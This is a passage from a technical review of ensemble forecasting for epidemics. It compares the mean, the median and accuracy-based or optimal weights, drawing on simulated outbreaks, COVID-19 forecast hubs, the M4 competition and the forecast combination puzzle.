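Suppose instead that the eight models form two families of four, as in the Spanish work, with an error correlation of 0.9 within each family and 0.2 between them. These correlations are invented for illustration. The average correlation over the 12 pairs within families and the 16 between them is (12 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.2) / 28 = 0.5. The formula is still exact with this average in place of r, as long as the variances are equal.

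| Models in the mean | Average correlation | Expected squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 10,000 | 100 |
| Four from one family | 0.9 | 9,250 | 96 |
| One from each family | 0.2 | 6,000 | 77 |
| Four from each family | 0.5 | 5,625 | 75 |
| Eight independent models | 0 | 1,250 | 35 |

The mean of the eight models, which belong to two families, has an RMSE of 75, while the mean of two independent models would have an RMSE of 71. Almost all the benefit of averaging the eight comes from including one model from each family, which gives an RMSE of 77. Adding the other six reduces it by only 2.

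Bias contributes to the RMSE separately. If every growth curve is 40 cases too low on average and every machine-learning model 40 too high, the average bias is zero and the RMSE stays at 75. If both families are 40 too high, b² adds 1,600 and the RMSE rises to 85. Adding more models with the same bias would not reduce the b² term.

Grimbeck measured error correlations for 15 models that forecast hospitalisations in simulated epidemics. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.228 on 324 epidemics simulated with Swedish population data, and 0.349 on 96 alternative versions of Norway's Delta and Omicron waves. If all the models had equal error variances, the formula would make them equivalent to about 3.6 independent models on the first dataset and 2.5 on the second. Four variants of one compartmental model, which differed only in whether the recovery rates were fixed or fitted,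 had especially similar errors.

Grimbeck drew random combinations of four to nine models and merged each one using the median. The lowest error achieved rose with the average correlation, but there were poor combinations at every level of correlation.

### When the mean is a good choice

The mean works best when some component models forecast too high and others too low. The machine-learning and population growth models did this on average during one calm month in Spain. Wang and colleagues warn that this is rare in practice, because most component models are too alike. A growth curve and a machine-learning model differ more than most pairs, but a sudden new wave can still make both forecasts too low.

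The components should also be about equally accurate. For two unbiased models with error standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the error variance of the mean is (s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂) / 4. If s₁ is the smaller, the mean beats the better model only when

s₂ / s₁ < √(r² + 3) − r

| Error correlation | The worse model's typical error can be at most |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.30 times the better model's |
| 0 | 1.73 times |
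| 0.5 | 1.30 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times |

For an equal-weight average to help, models with nearly the same errors need nearly the same accuracy, while models with independent errors can differ a good deal in accuracy. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods*, a review of ways to improve finished forecasts. They write that averaging helps when the models are diverse but reasonably good, and that weak models pull the result away from the truth.

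Models combined with an equal-weight mean should not produce wild forecasts, because every error shifts the mean in proportion to its size. With eight models, a single forecast that is 8,000 cases too high raises the mean by 1,000. The median is less affected by such forecasts.

The mean also suits a short history because it has no weights to estimate. Grimbeck proves that if all the models have the same bias, the same error variance and the same correlation with each other, no other weights that sum to one give a lower expected squared error. In that case, weights estimated from a short record would probably do worse than equal weights.

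### How the failure of a mean shows

A shared bias produces errors of the same sign for days or weeks. These errors can cancel out in the overall figures, because their sign may reverse as the epidemic changes phase. On the simulated Swedish epidemics, Grimbeck's 15-model mean had an estimated bias of only +37 hospitalisations overall, but the bias was +967 when transmission was at its lowest and −131 when transmission was high. Most of the models forecast too high after a wave had turned and too low while it was growing, so averaging them could not remove the error.

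If the models differ too much in accuracy, one of them consistently outperforms the mean. If some models occasionally produce extreme forecasts, the mean does well on most dates, but a few dates account for most of its squared error. In Grimbeck's comparison, the mean often ranked among the worst of the models and combinations, which Grimbeck attributes to occasional extreme forecasts from a minority of the models.

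### Evidence from outside epidemics

The largest body of evidence comes from the M competitions, in which forecasters predict thousands of time series from fields such as finance, industry and demography. According to Wang and colleagues, a simple average outperformed the individual models in the first competition, whose results were published in 1982.

The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series and was the first to deliberately include machine-learning methods. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The organisers' benchmark was the mean of three versions of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. All six pure machine-learning entries were less accurate than this benchmark, and only one was more accurate than a seasonally adjusted forecast that repeats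 the last value.

The top two entries used both statistics and machine learning, but neither is evidence for equal weights. The winner, whose average percentage error was almost 10% lower than the benchmark's, built both approaches into a single hybrid method. The runner-up combined seven statistical models and one machine-learning model, and used a machine-learning algorithm to set the weights. However, Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

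Sekitani and Murakami (2022), in *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods*, came closer to a direct test. They ran 31 methods on the M4 data, and the most accurate was a combination of a random forest with two statistical models, Theta and ARIMA. ARIMA forecasts from past values and past errors. Theta is itself an equal-weight mean: as *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) explains, it averages a straight-line trend with an exponential smoothing forecast, and it won the third M competition. In the table, a score of 1 matches the seasonally adjusted repeat of the last value, and lower is better:

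| Series | Theta | ARIMA | Random forest | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.872 | 1.059 | 0.925 | 0.818 |
| Quarterly | 0.933 | 0.985 | 1.002 | 0.900 |
| Monthly | 0.890 | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.861 |
| Weekly | 0.982 | 0.901 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| Daily | 0.993 | 0.966 | 1.028 | 0.986 |
| Hourly | 1.016 | 0.968 | 1.340 | 1.036 |
| All | 0.886 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.864 |

Overall, the combination beat all three components, of which a random forest was the worst on average. But on weekly, daily and hourly data, the combination did worse than the best component. On the hourly series, where the random forest did very badly, the combination did worse than both statistical models. Epidemic counts are usually daily or weekly, so the overall score overstates how promising the combination is for them.

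Two of the other combinations in the experiment show the effect of mixing model families. The separate scores of Theta and the random forest averaged 0.921, while their combination scored 0.881, slightly better than Theta alone. The separate scores of the random forest and gradient boosting, both built from decision trees, averaged 0.990, while their combination scored 0.981, worse than the random forest alone. Sekitani and Murakami do not state their weights, so these results are stronger evidence for combining different kinds of model than for equal weights.

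Forecasters still treat the equal-weight mean as a serious benchmark. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025), for example, compares the mean of four statistical models with foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many time series.

In hurricane forecasting, a single model has recently outperformed combinations of models. The US National Hurricane Center uses several "consensus" forecasts, some of which average other models while others weight and correct them. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that three of these were the best models for the paths of Atlantic storms over 2023–25. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, however, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind predicted storm paths two to five days ahead more accurately than every consensus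 forecast. Its forecast is also a mean, but of many runs of the same model.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September of the next season, the model was still predicting storm paths more accurately than all other publicly available models in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. The most accurate forecast of storm strength was a consensus that corrects its components for their recent biases.

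## Taking the median

The median depends on the exact size of only the middle one or two forecasts. For the others, it matters only whether they lie above or below the middle. The median is therefore much less sensitive to a single extreme forecast than the mean, because every error shifts the mean in proportion to its size. However, the median is more sensitive to the number of models in each family.

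### An example with two families

Suppose 100 cases occur one day. Four machine-learning models had forecast 120, 125, 130 and 160, and four population models had forecast 70, 80, 85 and 90. The mean of all eight is 107.5. The two middle forecasts are 90 and 120, so the median is 105. Both are close to 100 because the two types of model err in opposite directions.

If the model that forecast 160 goes wrong and gives 400 instead, the mean rises to 137.5. The median stays at 105 because both 160 and 400 are above it.

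Now suppose that no model goes wrong, but the forecaster adds a fifth machine-learning model, which forecasts 128. This is close to the other machine-learning forecasts and raises the mean only from 107.5 to 109.8. The median, however, moves from the gap between the two families to the fifth of the nine forecasts, which is 120, so its error rises from 5 cases to 20. The median would also move to 120 if, instead, any one of the population models failed to produce a forecast that day.

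When two families disagree, then, the median works much like a majority vote. Before using it, a forecaster should count the models in each family and keep the numbers equal. Another option is to take the median within each family and average the results:

| Forecasts (truth = 100) | Mean | Median | Average of the two family medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 107.5 | 105 | 105 |
| 160 becomes 400 | 137.5 | 105 | 105 |
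| A fifth machine-learning model forecasts 128 | 109.8 | 120 | 105.3 |
| 130 and 160 become 400 and 500 | 183.8 | 105 | 172.5 |

Averaging the family medians solves the counting problem but gives less protection against wild forecasts. In the last row, two of the eight forecasts are wild, but they make up half of their own family, which is enough to pull that family's median far too high.

Large collections of models have the same problem, because many of the models may be similar. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports highly correlated errors among the models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which limited the gain from combining them.

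### How far the protection goes

As Grimbeck explains, the median stays within the range of the sound forecasts as long as they are the majority. With eight models, this holds even if three forecasts are wildly wrong. If all three are far too high, the five sound forecasts are the five lowest, and the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth.

Bad forecasts can still move the median within the range of the sound ones. Suppose five sound forecasts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, with a median of 100. Adding three bad forecasts of 400 raises the median to 115, while the mean rises from 100 to 212.5.

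The median also does not protect against a mistake that most models share. If a new wave begins and all eight forecasts are too low, their median is also too low.

### What the protection costs

If all the models are sound, the median wastes information. For N independent forecasts with the same distribution of errors, its variance in large groups is approximately

1 / (4N × f(m)²)

Here f(m) is the height of the errors' probability curve at their median m. The more tightly the errors cluster around the middle, the higher the curve is there and the more accurate the median. For normally distributed errors with variance s², the height is 1/√(2πs²), which gives

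πs² / (2N) ≈ 1.57 × s²/N

The variance of the mean is s²/N. The median's variance is about 1.57 times as large, which makes its typical error about 25% larger. The median of 100 such forecasts is therefore about as accurate as the mean of 64. Grimbeck presents this factor as valid for any number of models, but it is too high for small groups. The factor is about 1.35 for eight models, and it is 1 for one or two models because the median then equals the mean.

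Correlated errors make the cost smaller still. If every pair of models has an error correlation of r, Grimbeck's formula for the median's variance is

r·s² + 1.57 × (1 − r)·s²/N

This formula differs from the one for the mean only by the factor of 1.57, which applies only to the part of the variance that averaging can reduce. Grimbeck measured an average correlation of 0.228 on simulated epidemics. With that correlation and 15 models, the median's variance is about 11% higher than the mean's, and its typical error is only about 5% higher.

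A few unreliable models can easily outweigh this cost. Suppose the errors are independent, but a share α of the models have typical errors κ times as large as the rest. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor of

(1 − α) + α·κ²

If one model in 15 is unreliable, this factor exceeds 1.57 once that model's typical error is about three times that of the others. Grimbeck assumes that unreliable models don't change the median's variance. This is slightly too favourable to the median, as the example with three forecasts of 400 shows.

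The median can also be better when all models are equally reliable but occasionally make very large errors. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, so very large errors are more common. With Laplace errors, the general formula gives the median a variance of s²/(2N), half that of the mean. The choice between mean and median therefore depends largely on how often real models make very large errors, and whether they do so at the same time.

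### A test on 324 simulated outbreaks

The most detailed recent comparison is *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, which Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee published in July 2026. They used Covasim, which simulates how an infection spreads from person to person, to create outbreaks in a population of one million. They varied four properties of the disease, such as the probability that a case with symptoms becomes severe, setting each to half its default value, the default or double the default. They ran each of the 81 combinations with four patterns of mobility: real Swedish data, a seasonal cycle, sudden lockdowns and no change. This produced 324 outbreaks, each 300 days long.

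Every 20 days, 14 component models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days later. Two fitted exponential curves, five were autoregressive (they forecast from recent values) and seven were mechanistic. The exponential curves are the closest to population models, but they have no upper limit, and the study included no modern machine-learning models. It therefore tested the median on a mixture of model families, but not on growth curves combined with machine learning. The mixture was also unbalanced, since six of the seven mechanistic models were versions of the same compartmental model.

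Béchade and colleagues compared six aggregation rules. Besides the mean and the median, there were three weighted averages, with weights set by regression, by minimising RMSE or by minimising WIS. The sixth was a new adaptive rule based on ranks, which works as follows:

1. Estimate the effective reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person currently infects.
2. Use it to place the day in one of five phases, from minimal transmission (below 0.5) to very high transmission (3 or more).
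3. Select the five models with the best average ranks in that phase during training.
4. Weight each by the inverse of its average rank, so that a model with an average rank of 4 gets twice the weight of one with an average rank of 8.

The team trained the weights on a random half of the outbreaks and tested all six rules on the other half. On WIS, which takes account of the stated uncertainty, the adaptive rule came first overall and in every phase except high transmission, where the median was best. The median and the WIS-based weights were close behind, and all three beat every component model. On RMSE, which ignores the stated uncertainty, no combination beat the best components overall.

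The adaptive rule also had favourable conditions, because its training and test outbreaks came from the same simulator. Its accuracy fell quickly when the team trained it on less than about 15% of the outbreaks (around 50), which is still far more than a forecaster would have for a new disease.

### The same rules on real data

Béchade and colleagues then tested the rules on COVID-19 hospital data from Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States in 2020. They refitted the component models to each country's data but kept the weights from the simulated outbreaks. The table gives the MAPE as a fraction, so 0.27 means an average error of 27%. The naive baseline uses the average of the past seven days as its forecast.

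| | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive rank-based rule | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Weights minimising RMSE | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Weights minimising WIS | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 1.45 |
| Regression weights | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Best component model | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Naive baseline | 0.26 | 0.38 |

At 14 days, the median was the only combination that beat the naive baseline of assuming no change, even though only one component model did.

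The mean's error of 145% exceeds the components' average error of 71%, which would be impossible if both were calculated on the same dates. The dates differed because the team left out the worst 5% of each model's forecasts, as some models occasionally failed to fit the data and gave extreme results. If each of the 14 models failed on a different 5% of dates, this would remove the failures from the components' own scores, but up to 70% of the mean forecasts would still contain one. The gap therefore suggests that different models failed on different dates, which is when the median helps most.

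The median also had the best average rank on WIS at both horizons and on RMSE at 14 days, while the adaptive rule was slightly better on RMSE at 7 days. The adaptive rule beat the median in 27% of the 7-day forecasts and 40% of the 14-day forecasts. In Sweden, the adaptive rule had a slightly lower average WIS than the median (73.8 against 77.4), but the outbreaks used to train it had drawn on Swedish population and mobility data. With one forecast every 20 days, the test on real data has fewer than 100 forecasts at each horizon, so small differences are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

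### Disagreement as a warning

The same simulated outbreaks show that disagreement between the component models can help predict the median's error. Béchade and colleagues measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the component forecasts divided by their mean. This coefficient had a correlation of 0.51 with the median's percentage error seven days ahead. They calculated that the correlation could reach only about 0.6 even with an unbiased set of models.

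The error was usually small when the models agreed closely, but it could be large or small when they disagreed widely. One reason may be that a single extreme forecast affects the coefficient of variation much more than it affects the median. In the two-family example, changing 160 to 400 raises the coefficient from 0.27 to 0.74 but leaves the median at 105. The authors want more validation before anyone uses the measure to judge real forecasts.

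### Heavy-tailed errors

In a thesis Gerlee supervised, Grimbeck studied the same 324 outbreaks to find out why the median does well. Grimbeck added the 96 scenarios for Norway's Delta and Omicron waves and a fifteenth model, based on the renewal equation, which forecasts new hospitalisations from past ones.

On the 324 outbreaks, every component model's errors were roughly symmetric but had heavier tails than a normal distribution. This alone does not prove that the median is the better rule, because the median would also fail if all the models made their largest errors on the same dates. A comparison with the renewal equation model is more informative. That model and the median had the same average rank and similar errors up to the 73rd percentile, but beyond that the model's errors grew much larger. The median was no more accurate on most dates, but it avoided the worst failures. Some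 component model was almost always more accurate than the median, but which one kept changing.

The median was also less biased than the mean when transmission was at its lowest, overestimating by 635 hospitalisations compared with 967 for the mean. When transmission was high, it underestimated by 137, about the same as the mean.

The median did less well in the Norwegian scenarios. It had no clear advantage over the renewal equation model even among the largest errors, and three trained rules had slightly better average ranks (0.33 to 0.35, compared with 0.37 for the median, where 0 is best and 1 is worst). Grimbeck attributes this to the same models remaining accurate throughout, because the scenarios varied vaccination, self-isolation and reopening but not the disease itself.

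Grimbeck also tried to improve the median by using past errors to correct the component forecasts. The corrected version beat the ordinary median only 20% of the time on the 324 outbreaks and 32% of the time on the Norwegian scenarios.

### Why the European hub switched to the median

An earlier paper, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023), evaluated a year of forecasts that teams submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub before anyone knew the outcomes. The hub covered 32 countries. When it began in March 2021, it combined the forecasts by taking their mean at each quantile. Its organisers noticed that a few highly unusual forecasts made the combined forecast extremely uncertain, so they switched to the median on 26 July 2021. The US hub had made the same change a year earlier.

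Sherratt and colleagues later applied both rules to the whole year. The table shows interval scores relative to a baseline that repeats the latest count, so values below 1 are better than the baseline:

| Weeks ahead | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
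| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

For cases, the mean and median were about equally good up to two weeks ahead, and the median was better after that. For deaths, the median was far better, and the mean did worse than the baseline at the three shortest horizons. The mean's scores for deaths improved as the horizon lengthened, while the median's barely changed. This odd pattern suggests that a few extreme short-term forecasts dominated the results. Weighting the models by past accuracy made the mean much better for deaths but did not improve the median.

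The comparison included no formal test of whether the differences could be due to chance, but the advantage for deaths is large and appears at every horizon.

### A closer result in Germany and Poland

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found much smaller differences. They had chosen the median as their main rule before the study began, which prevented them from picking the winner afterwards. The study covered ten weeks in autumn 2020. A follow-up, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covered 12 weeks of forecasts in early 2021. The average WIS was:

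| | Mean, autumn 2020 | Median, autumn 2020 | Mean, early 2021 | Median, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, 1 week ahead | 10,677 | 8,094 | 5,277 | 4,660 |
| German cases, 2 weeks ahead | 27,290 | 25,017 | 13,662 | 12,734 |
| German deaths, 1 week ahead | 138 | 135 | 152 | 150 |
| German deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 174 | 216 | 219 | 225 |
| Polish cases, 1 week ahead | 8,320 | 8,862 | 4,784 | 4,403 |
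| Polish cases, 2 weeks ahead | 23,598 | 24,620 | 15,573 | 16,241 |
| Polish deaths, 1 week ahead | 163 | 148 | 114 | 103 |
| Polish deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 362 | 289 | 152 | 137 |

The median had the lower score in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Many of the gaps are small, and each score averages at most 12 weekly forecasts, so this is only weak evidence for the median.

The result may be closer because the organisers removed some implausible forecasts before combining the rest, which protects the mean from the errors that harm it most. But when they recalculated the 2020 results with all available forecasts, the scores changed little. A short study of two countries also has fewer chances to include a very inaccurate forecast than a year of forecasts for 32 countries.

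The 2020 study includes a clear example of the median's benefit. On 30 November, six models forecast deaths in Poland, and one predicted a new rise. That model pulled the mean noticeably upwards but had less effect on the median.

Outside epidemiology, *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026), a paper on electricity networks, also describes the results of comparing the mean and the median as mixed and largely dependent on the data.

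### Odd shapes from a few models

The median can also distort the stated uncertainty, especially when there are few models and they disagree. The hubs take the median separately for each quantile, so neighbouring quantiles of the combined forecast can come from different models. Suppose three models give these quantiles:

| | 25% quantile | 50% quantile | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 90 | 140 |
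| Model B | 97 | 100 | 103 |
| Model C | 120 | 150 | 180 |
| Median | 97 | 100 | 140 |
| Mean | 92 | 113 | 141 |

The median forecast puts a 25% probability on the range from 97 to 100 and another 25% on the range from 100 to 140. None of the three models has a forecast this lopsided. The median forecast does because its first two quantiles come from model B and its third from model A. The mean forecast spreads the probability more evenly.

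In the 2 November 2020 forecasts of Polish cases, Bracher and colleagues found that the median forecast's 25% and 50% quantiles were almost identical one week ahead, as were its 50% and 75% quantiles two weeks ahead. The mean gave a more symmetric forecast, which they considered more realistic.

Adding models usually makes such gaps smaller. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded from past influenza and COVID-19 forecasts that reliable accuracy requires more than three models, and that adding further models brings diminishing returns. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the European hub's forecasts. According to Grimbeck's summary of their work, accuracy improved most when the number of models rose from two to four.

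### When the minority is right

An extreme forecast has little effect on the median, whether that forecast is right or wrong. This matters most when an epidemic changes direction, because only a few models may detect the change in time.

In Poland, the third COVID-19 wave peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. Bracher and colleagues report that two detailed simulation models built by Polish teams predicted the downturn well. The teams had expected the tighter restrictions of 27 March and allowed for possible seasonal effects. Most other models and the median predicted that cases would keep rising. Over the 12 weeks, one of the two Polish models had an average WIS of 11,380 for cases two weeks ahead, compared with 16,241 for the median.

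The median also missed the start of that wave in Germany. Cases began to rise again in late February 2021 as the Alpha variant spread, but most models did not distinguish between variants and reacted only once the rise was visible in the case counts. Two models began to account for the variant on 1 March, and one of them immediately went from the lowest forecast to the highest. A forecaster looking only at the numbers could easily have wrongly concluded that this model had failed.

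## Weighting models by their past accuracy

The median gives an outlying model little influence, even if that model has been the most accurate for months. A weighted average can give such a model more influence, but this helps only if the record is long enough to measure past accuracy and past accuracy predicts future accuracy.

### Weights based on each model's own error

The simplest trained rule makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the model's RMSE:

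wᵢ = (1/RMSEᵢ) / Σ (1/RMSEⱼ)

If a growth curve has an RMSE of 100 cases and a machine-learning model has one of 150, weighting by inverse RMSE gives them weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Weighting by inverse squared error favours the better model more strongly, with weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Wang and colleagues report that Stock and Watson generalised the rule in 1998 by raising the mean squared error to a power k. Equal weights correspond to k = 0, inverse RMSE to k = ½ and inverse squared error to k = 1. With k = 2 the weights become 0.84 and 0.16, and for very large k the best model gets almost all the weight.

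The forecaster also has to decide how far back to measure accuracy. Bates and Granger proposed using only the most recent errors, or discounting older ones by a constant factor. With a factor of 1.1 per day, a squared error from a week ago counts about half as much as today's. Short windows and heavy discounting let the weights adjust quickly when one model starts to outperform another, but also make them noisier.

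### The sign of the errors and their correlation

An RMSE doesn't show whether a model forecasts too high or too low. Suppose one model's forecasts are always 40 cases too high and another's are always 60 too low. Inverse-RMSE weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the combined error is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. If the second model's forecasts are instead always 60 too high, the weights stay the same, but the combined forecast is 48 cases too high, which is worse than the first model alone.

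With three models, inverse-error weights can even do worse than the mean. Let two machine-learning models each be 40 cases too high and a growth curve 60 too low:

| | Weight of the growth curve | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | +6.7 |
| Inverse RMSE | 0.25 | +15.0 |
| Inverse squared error | 0.18 | +21.8 |

The growth curve is the least accurate model, but it is the only one whose errors offset those of the others. The errors would cancel exactly if its weight were 0.4, but both weighting rules move its weight away from that value.

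Inverse-error weights also ignore error correlation. Two nearly identical models each get a full weight, although the second adds almost no information.

### The best weights for two models

Bates and Granger derived weights that do take correlation into account. Assume two unbiased models with error standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and an error correlation of r. If the first model has weight w, the combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and its variance is

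V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁s₂

The variance is lowest where its slope is zero:

2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s₁s₂ = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the optimal weight:

**w\* = (s₂² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)**

When r is zero, this is the inverse-squared-error weight. The table compares the rules for models with RMSEs of 100 and 150:

| Error correlation | Mean | Inverse RMSE | Inverse squared error | Optimal weights | Optimal weight of the better model |
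|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 66 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 90 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 104 | 101 | 98 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 117 | 113 | 88 | 1.64 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the optimal combination beats the better model by only 2 cases, and the three simpler rules all do worse than that model.

In the last row, the better model's weight exceeds 1, which makes the other weight −0.64. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that this happens whenever the correlation between the models' errors is higher than the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 100/150 or 0.67. With a negative weight, the combination uses the worse model to estimate the shared error and subtract it. If the better model forecasts 800 cases and the worse one 1,000, the combined forecast is 673, below both.

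Such weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If the forecaster estimates a correlation of 0.9 but the true value is 0.5, the weights give an RMSE of 142 instead of the expected 88. Many forecasters therefore require weights to lie between 0 and 1.

For more than two models, the formula uses a matrix of error variances and covariances. With eight models, this means estimating eight variances and 28 covariances.

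### Regression and stacking

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a forecaster can obtain the same weights by regression, with past outcomes as the value to explain and past forecasts as the inputs. They preferred a version that adds an intercept w₀ and lets the weights sum to any number:

y = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + error

The intercept corrects for bias, so the component models no longer have to be unbiased. But the correction relies on the past bias continuing. In an epidemic, a correction learned while cases are falling can shift forecasts in the wrong direction once cases rise.

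Regression also gives unreliable weights when forecasts move together. In the earlier example of perfectly correlated errors, the growth curve was 30 cases too low on average, and the machine-learning forecast was always 80 cases higher than the growth curve. Weights of ½ and ½ with an intercept of −10 therefore fit the past exactly as well as weights of 1 and 0 with an intercept of +30, or even 5 and −4 with an intercept of +350. Real forecasts are rarely perfectly correlated, but when they are close to it, small changes in the data can change the weights a lot.

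Wang and colleagues cite studies from 1992 in which forbidding negative weights made regression at least as accurate and robust as the simple average. Another study found that unrestricted regression did very badly with many forecasts. Regression weights also did badly when Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee carried them over from simulated outbreaks to real ones.

Stacking extends the idea by training another model, often called a meta-model, to combine the forecasts. The simplest meta-model is a regression. A neural network or a set of decision trees can also learn to give more weight to one component model when cases are rising and to another when they are falling. The meta-model has to learn from forecasts of data that the component models didn't train on, because otherwise it would favour the models that overfitted their training data most.

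Flexible meta-models need many examples. The runner-up in the M4 competition set its weights using 42 features of each time series, and it could learn from 100,000 series. A forecaster with one country and one or two epidemic waves has far less data, and an attempt at stacking failed in the Spanish work.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

Weights estimated to be optimal often produce worse forecasts than equal weights, even though in theory optimal weights can't do worse, because equal weights are among the options. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

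The usual explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the weights. Suppose two models are equally accurate in the long run, each with an RMSE of 100 and uncorrelated errors, but the forecaster has seen only four forecasts from each:

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of model A | +50 | −70 | +90 | −50 | 67 |
| Error of model B | −70 | −90 | +50 | +250 | 140 |

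After three forecasts, the two models have the same total squared error, so inverse-squared-error weighting gives each a weight of 0.5. Model A's weight then rises to 0.81 because the other model makes one large error in the fourth forecast. With these new weights, future combined forecasts have an expected RMSE of 83, compared with 71 for the unweighted mean.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of error. The two-model formula shows when it matters. Let D be the denominator of w\*, which is also the variance of the difference between the two models' errors. The variance of the combined error is then

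V(w) = V(w\*) + D·(w − w\*)²

Equal weights therefore add D·(½ − w\*)² to the lowest possible variance. An estimated weight that is right on average and independent of the next forecast errors adds D times its own variance. Estimating the weight thus gives a lower variance than equal weights only if the estimate's typical error is smaller than the distance between w\* and ½.

If errors are normally distributed, estimating the optimal weight from T independent past forecasts, rather than knowing it, raises the expected squared error by a fraction of 1/(T − 2), or 12.5% for 10 forecasts and 3.6% for 30. For two models with RMSEs of 100 and 150 and a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights beat equal ones with as few as seven past forecasts. With RMSEs of 100 and 110 at the same correlation, they need 85, which is more than three years of data for non-overlapping 14-day forecasts.

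A simulation by Claeskens and colleagues is consistent with this arithmetic. They generated 30 observations of a random process, made two forecasts of the next value and estimated the weights from the 30 observations. They repeated this a million times for each of several settings. The forecasting models used the true parameters, so all the estimation error came from the weights. The table shows the variance of the forecast error in two of the settings. The figures for the better forecast alone follow from the equations of the process.

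| | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts equally accurate | 1.190 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| One forecast much better | 2.316 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights did 3–4% worse than equal weights. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weights did about 15% better than equal weights, mostly by almost ignoring the worse forecast. They did only about 1% better than the better forecast alone.

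Weights that ignored the correlation between the models' errors were always close to the best choice in both settings. Smith and Wallis also support leaving the correlation out, as Bates and Granger had suggested 40 years earlier. In theory this discards useful information, but a poor estimate of the correlation can make the combined forecast less accurate than using no estimate at all.

A compromise is to move the estimated weights part of the way towards equality. If the optimal weight is 0.6 and the estimate has a typical error of 0.16, keeping 28% of the estimate's distance from 0.5 gives the lowest expected error. An estimate of 0.8 would become 0.58.

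### Why better weights are hard to detect

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) give a different explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. Forecasters usually fit each component model separately and then choose the weights. Frazier and colleagues show that in large samples, errors in fitting the models can hide the effect of the weights. Standard statistical tests then rarely find a significant difference between two weightings, even if one is better.

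In one simulation, the best weight for the first model was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a test of whether estimated weights beat equal ones detected the advantage less than half the time. So when a study finds no significant difference between estimated weights and the mean, the estimated weights may still be better.

Their solution is to fit the component models and the weights in a single step, choosing all the parameters to minimise the error of the combination. They report that this removed the puzzle in an example with daily stock returns. However, forecasting hubs receive finished forecasts and can't refit the models behind them. Fitting a growth curve and a random forest in one step would also be difficult because their fitting procedures have little in common.

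Estimation error can make trained weights perform worse when the record is short, while low statistical power can make their advantage hard to detect even when the record is longer. Most epidemic forecasters have short records, so estimation error is the more immediate concern for them.

In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) add several other causes. A sudden change in the process can make past errors a poor guide to the best weights. Researchers often remove weak models before comparing the rules, which favours the mean. They may also be less likely to mention the mean when it does badly.

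Qian and colleagues also distinguish between two goals for a combined forecast. If one model is already close to the best possible forecast, the goal should be to match it. If the models have different flaws, the goal can be to beat them all, but this requires more precise weights and so more data. Forecasters rarely know which situation applies, so Qian and colleagues suggest including the simple mean as another candidate forecast and letting the weighting method set its weight.

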